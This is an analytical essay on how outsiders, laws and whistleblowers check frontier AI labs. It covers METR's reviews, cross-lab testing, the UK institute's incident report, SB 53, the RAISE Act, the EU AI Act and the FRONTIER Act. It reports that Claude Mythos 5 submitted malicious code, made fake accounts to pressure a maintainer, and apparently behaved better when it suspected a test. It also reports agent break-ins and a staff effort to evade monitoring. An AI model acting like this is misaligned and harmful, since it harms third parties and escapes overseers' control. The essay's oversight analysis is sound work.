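A second evaluator could avoid much of this problem. It would read the same redacted evidence under the same duty of confidentiality, and publish only whether it agreed with METR. The public would learn no trade secrets but would no longer depend on a single team's judgement. This is probably the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings. Neither lab has announced anything like it.

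METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR later issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. The criticism and the revision suggest that outside reviews are not only for show.

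Short visits have also found faults that the labs had missed. According to METR's *Updates*, one staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to evade the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with one from Redwood Research. Both labs had a strong reason to want these weaknesses found, since an agent that escapes monitoring can damage the lab itself. Outside evaluators face the least conflict when a finding lets a lab fix something and doesn't challenge a decision it has already made.

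### How independent is METR?

Critics doubt that METR can restrain a lab at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic socially and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

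METR's critical reviews are some evidence that friendship hasn't stopped it from objecting. They are weaker evidence about how it would behave in a crisis, because the stakes were moderate in each of its November reports on Anthropic. METR has not yet had to tell the public that Anthropic should stop training a model the company wanted to finish.

METR's finances give it some protection. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need fees from the labs it studies. Its dependence on labs for access is harder to remove. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, it carried out 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. When a lab keeps its weights private, an evaluator that falls out with the lab can still test the public product but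 can't see the internal records.

The comparison with bank examiners fails here because a bank can't ask its examiner to leave. Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators, which suggests that it also sees this weakness.

Labs have a security reason to admit few outsiders, since every organisation with access to unreleased models and internal records is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Good security is expensive, which favours a few well-funded evaluators over many small ones. But with so few, random assignment can't do much, and a mistake or bias in one evaluator affects a large part of what the public knows.

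### When rivals test each other

Another lab has the skill and equipment to test a model properly, and it doesn't need the developer's money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

Both labs reported some results that were unfavorable to their own models. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in simulated high-stakes situations. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of its hallucination questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but made more mistakes.

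A rival lab has a motive to look hard for faults, because each one it publishes may win it customers. But it also has motives to be gentle. Its own models will be evaluated next, and a harsh report invites a harsh one in return. Like the cigarette makers, it may fear that bad news about one product will make people distrust them all. Either lab can also stop cooperating at any time, so a report that caused commercial damage might be the last.

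These pressures could cancel out, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. Anthropic ranked o3 above its own model, which is evidence against the idea that labs will use such tests mainly to attack each other. But the ranking doesn't show that either lab published everything it found, since each knew in advance that the other would read its report.

The choice of tests can also skew the results. A lab designs its internal tests around the faults it has seen in its own models, and may have trained those models to do well on them. A rival's model is new to the tests, so it may look worse than it is. But the tests may also reveal failures that the rival never thought to test for, which is the main benefit of having another lab run them. Anthropic has similarly said that no single team could explore every useful test.

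If more labs took part, they could avoid testing in pairs. Anthropic could test OpenAI, OpenAI could test Google, and Google could test Anthropic, so that no lab could punish its own tester. An outside body could draw the order by lot each year. The labs would still share an interest in making the industry look safe, and would still have to trust competitors with their products. Testing only public models would reduce the need for that trust, but would leave out the internal models that embedded evaluators most want to study.

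### Government testers

A public institute has nothing to sell and no rival product. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an unwelcome result in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During one of its tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said nobody was harmed.

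The institute then replayed the situation to find out why the model had done it. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make an attack less likely. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected that someone was watching.

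In its own assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This was more candid than its first account of the July break-ins, which it later had to correct in several places. Anthropic also had less room to minimise the problem, because the institute held the records and was going to publish.

The institute wasn't neutral either. It had run the test with an open internet connection and the model's safeguards against hacking switched off, so a report blaming the model also drew attention away from the institute's own mistake. It did publish the test conditions, so readers can divide the blame themselves. Government testers may also be more cautious about what they say if their government wants to attract AI companies to the country or use their models.

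Government testers often depend on the lab to publish their findings. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with several private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. It said it had given testers early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates, and that it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so the results of a strict government test can still reach the public as a mild paragraph in a company document. The British institute's October report avoided that problem because the institute wrote and published it.

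### Public scorecards

Evaluators don't need access to a lab to produce a scorecard. They grade each company on what it has published or is willing to answer, so a lab can't prevent a bad grade by refusing to cooperate, and it usually loses points for staying silent.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' policies and practices in its safety index, with help from a panel of outside reviewers. In its questionnaire, the institute asks each company whether outsiders tested a particular model before release and, if so, which organisations tested it and which dangers they examined. A company can't answer this by saying only that it "works with external experts". In its 2025 reply, OpenAI listed its testers and the versions they saw in one public document, which is a small improvement.

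The institute's 2026 review had less effect on the labs' weakened or abandoned promises to pause, because a low grade doesn't change what a lab's competitors do.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure, not safety. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, testing and how people use a model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because companies submitted reports at the researchers' request and disclosed information they had previously kept private. The average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed many of the questions by then, so the fall isn't a precise measure of how much more secretive companies had become, but it suggests that they had mostly learned to answer the old questions.

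A transparency score gives a lab the same credit for publishing a poor result as for publishing a good one, so an honest lab doesn't lose points for having looked for problems. But the score counts every question equally. A company that answers ten easy questions about its documentation gains more than one that reveals how often its agents broke into other people's computers, although the second disclosure is far more useful to the public and far harder for the company to make.

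## What do laws and protections for employees add?

A lab can ignore a scorecard or end an evaluator's access, but it is legally required to follow a statute. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful models disclose some of what they know about the dangers. The California and New York laws require a lab to publish a safety policy, follow it, and report serious incidents. A law can also require a lab to let outsiders check its work, but these two don't.

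The American laws also cover only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. They don't require a lab to release a text detector, publish a hallucination rate or count the fraudsters it has banned.

### What each law requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

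New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

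The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties cover the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, separate from the one on marking AI content, explains how to comply. Labs that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), reports on how well people can monitor a model's reasoning become filings to that office under the Code.

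| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Safety policy | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office by labs that sign the Code |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for labs that sign the Code |
| Incident reports | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
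| Outside checks | Not required | Not required | The Code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, and the AI Office can test models itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Much of this information goes to officials and never reaches the public. California keeps labs' assessments of internally used models confidential. Its yearly report on incidents will be anonymized, so a customer may learn that an incident happened but not which company was responsible.

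California's legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, among other changes. An earlier version also required yearly independent audits. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was stricter. Its penalties for a first violation could reach 10% of a model's computing cost, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would be $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's.

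The narrower definition of an incident could exclude cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's agents did that.

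### How a binding promise can become a weaker one

xAI risked little more than criticism when it released a model in August 2025 that exceeded the company's own limit on lying. Under SB 53, a large lab that breaks its published framework also risks a penalty, which gives it a reason to promise less.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law just before it took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it weakened in February 2026.

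Most companies' lawyers would probably recommend the same approach. The public still learns more from the voluntary policy than from the legal document, but according to Gallagher, only the legal document, which is vaguer, is legally binding.

### When would concealment stop paying?

In early 2026, Gallagher put Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $20 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes at that rate. If its revenue has grown since then, the penalty is even smaller by comparison.

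Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost such a lab $20 million in lost sales, or about nine hours' revenue. A lab that cared only about money would hide the incident unless

p × (F + L) > 20,

where p is the chance that somebody exposes the concealment, F is the fine, and L is everything else the lab would lose through exposure, such as customers and staff. F and L are in millions of dollars.

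The table shows how high p must be to make concealment unprofitable. It includes the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation.

| Law | Largest fine | Chance of exposure needed if the fine is the only loss | Chance needed if other losses are $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough | 20% |
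| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough | 19% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 100 days | $100 million | 20% | 10% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The fine for one violation of California's SB 53 can't deter this lab by itself, even if exposure is certain. If exposure would also bring $100 million of other losses, a 20% chance of it is enough to deter the lab, with or without the fine. The law therefore has to work mainly by making exposure more likely or more damaging. It may do so, because a lawsuit by the state would publicise what the lab had hidden. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions loss of public goodwill alongside the penalties.

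The fines in the table are maximums, and courts and regulators often impose less. But one act of concealment could involve several violations, such as a missing report and a false statement. If disclosure would delay a flagship model by a month, the lab could lose far more than $20 million, so p, F or L would have to be much higher.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks.

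Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the lab's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months to the lab and the government at the same time. The lab would then have to publish the report, with redactions that officials could challenge.

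These rules would remove some of the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have placed on embedded evaluators. An IVO would have a legal right to see unredacted records and speak to staff, and the lab couldn't keep the IVO's findings from the government. But the lab would still choose and pay the IVO, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there.

The bill has some protection against lenient verifiers. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the lab had ignored its advice. Officials could also order a new assessment to try to reproduce an earlier finding, much like Gujarat's repeat readings. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the work without this limit on liability,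 but it would also give a careless IVO less to fear.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed a much longer draft in June within hours of its release.

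The bill would also take away states' power to impose their own requirements on AI developers for disclosing, auditing or reporting catastrophic risks, so it would replace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also block audit rules like those in SB 315, an Illinois bill. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the state's legislature had passed SB 315.

### Who should write the standards?

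Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act because other high-stakes industries don't let companies have the final say on their own safety. Drug companies don't approve their own trials, and listed companies don't sign off their own accounts. They argue that licensing would also build expertise outside the labs and give insurers a trusted basis for pricing the risks. Freedman has a stake in the idea because he runs Fathom, which promotes it.

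Their comparison with Boeing is less reassuring than they suggest, because official oversight can still depend heavily on the company being overseen. Before two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the American aviation regulator had let the company's employees do much of the certification work.

Gallagher objects that an audit proves little if the company wrote itself an easy standard. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

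This objection applies strongly to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. It applies less to the IVOs, which would judge whether a framework was adequate. But the bill defines "adequate" loosely, accepting safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lab could justify a large risk by predicting enormous benefits, and a verifier would struggle to prove the prediction wrong.

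Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued against writing detailed standards into law now. As Gallagher summarises the argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best, so technologists should lead. On this view, SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength.

The history of hallucination tests supports Ball's argument. A law written in 2024 might sensibly have required every lab to report its SimpleQA score, but by 2026 OpenAI was using tests that were closer to its customers' conversations. xAI's claim that its limit on lying didn't suit coding models points to a similar problem.

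The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this problem by licensing verifiers instead of naming tests, an approach King praises in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't want labs to write them either. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a government regulator oversees the board.

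Some useful rules don't depend on the technology. A law could require a lab to state, for any test it uses, how many questions it asked, how many times it ran the test and how it chose the published result. Disclosing those facts would have addressed much of the criticism of Astra's changing hallucination rate.

### Employees as a source of information

Regulators can't penalise a lab for hiding a problem they never hear about, and employees often know about it first. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter. According to Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), they said of AI companies that they themselves were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", and they objected to broad confidentiality agreements.

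Small individual chances of reporting can add up. Suppose that 22 people know about a hidden incident and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 20%, enough to make concealment unprofitable under SB 53 in the example with $100 million of other losses. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the combined chance falls to about 4%, and concealment is unprofitable only if the lab stands to lose more than $450 million. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so one dismissal may silence many people.

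SB 53 forbids labs from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Labs must remind these employees of their rights every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and Steptoe notes that employees can sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule helps employees when the company had both a legitimate and a retaliatory reason for the dismissal.

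SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and California's legislators removed contractors from it. It mainly covers reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. The law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, although the public learned about OpenAI's text watermark and its agents' use of the German wiki largely because insiders and outside researchers talked to the press.

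European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors as well as employees, and sometimes people who go public, for instance after the authorities fail to act on a report. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law offers some protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

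The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section either. It would let anyone report an incident to the government confidentially, and would require labs to give IVOs access to their staff. But it doesn't prohibit labs from punishing employees for what they tell an IVO.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed why that omission matters. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had been involved in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October and described an allegation that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

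OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no more specific reason.

The researchers deny that they mishandled information. Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator the company had brought in to examine the break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

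Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because the information was unwelcome or went to an evaluator. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared, whether METR's agreement covered it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that didn't embarrass it, none of which is public.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to guard its information, even from METR, and it may also owe its former employees some privacy. But an independent reviewer could read the evidence in confidence and publish only whether the dismissals matched the company's normal practice.

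In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. *The Right to Warn* reports that the main official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. Two disputes don't prove a policy of retaliation, since any company with valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people for sharing them.

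California's law might not help the three researchers much. METR isn't on the list of protected recipients, so under SB 53 they would probably need to show that OpenAI had punished them for raising a serious danger with someone on that list, such as a manager. The researchers also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, the case could make OpenAI's staff less willing to talk to the evaluators it invited in November, even if the company had good grounds for dismissing all three.

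### Would these duties lead labs to test less?

A duty to disclose existing results can discourage a lab from producing new ones, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. The size of this effect depends on the wording of the law.

Requiring a lab to follow its published framework encourages it to promise fewer tests. If the law also requires it to publish the results of those tests, the lab has a reason to run its most worrying tests informally, outside the framework. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require each model's report to include every catastrophic-risk assessment conducted "pursuant to the frontier AI framework", along with the results.

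Incident reporting laws can also tempt labs to avoid looking for incidents, because the deadline begins only when a lab learns enough. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only by searching its old test records. Suppose such a search has a 10% chance of revealing an incident that would cost $20 million to report. The reporting duty then adds $2 million to the expected cost of searching, which a lab could avoid by not searching. Laws also differ on when the deadline starts to run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's limit as 72 hours after the lab determines that an incident has occurred, which could reward a lab for deciding slowly. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would start once the lab knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

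Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a model's attempt to deceive its developer doesn't count as a reportable incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Labs can therefore look for deception without having to tell the government about every case they find. The exemption should be narrow, or a lab could avoid reporting an embarrassing accident by describing it as part of a test.

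A duty to test is the more direct remedy. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including with simulated attacks, so a lab can't avoid the law by choosing not to look for dangers. The FRONTIER Act would come close to this. It would require every framework to explain how the lab assesses each model for dangerous abilities, and an IVO could criticise weak monitoring. But a lab could still choose easy tests or stop after the first good result. The duty works best if somebody else chooses some of the tests, or if the law treats an untested model as dangerous.

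Protection for good-faith testing would encourage labs to do more than the minimum. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that finds a pollution violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. A similar rule for AI labs would matter little under SB 53, where the fine is tiny, but much more under the EU's 3% maximum.

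The agency excludes repeated violations and violations that someone else has already found. Under the same rules, Anthropic could have qualified for protection for the incidents it found in its own records, but OpenAI couldn't have qualified for the break-in that Hugging Face had already detected.

Outside researchers need protection too, because they can run the tests a lab would rather avoid. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act gives them a safe harbour, so a researcher who tests a model uninvited and finds an embarrassing jailbreak still depends on the lab's promise not to sue them or close their account.
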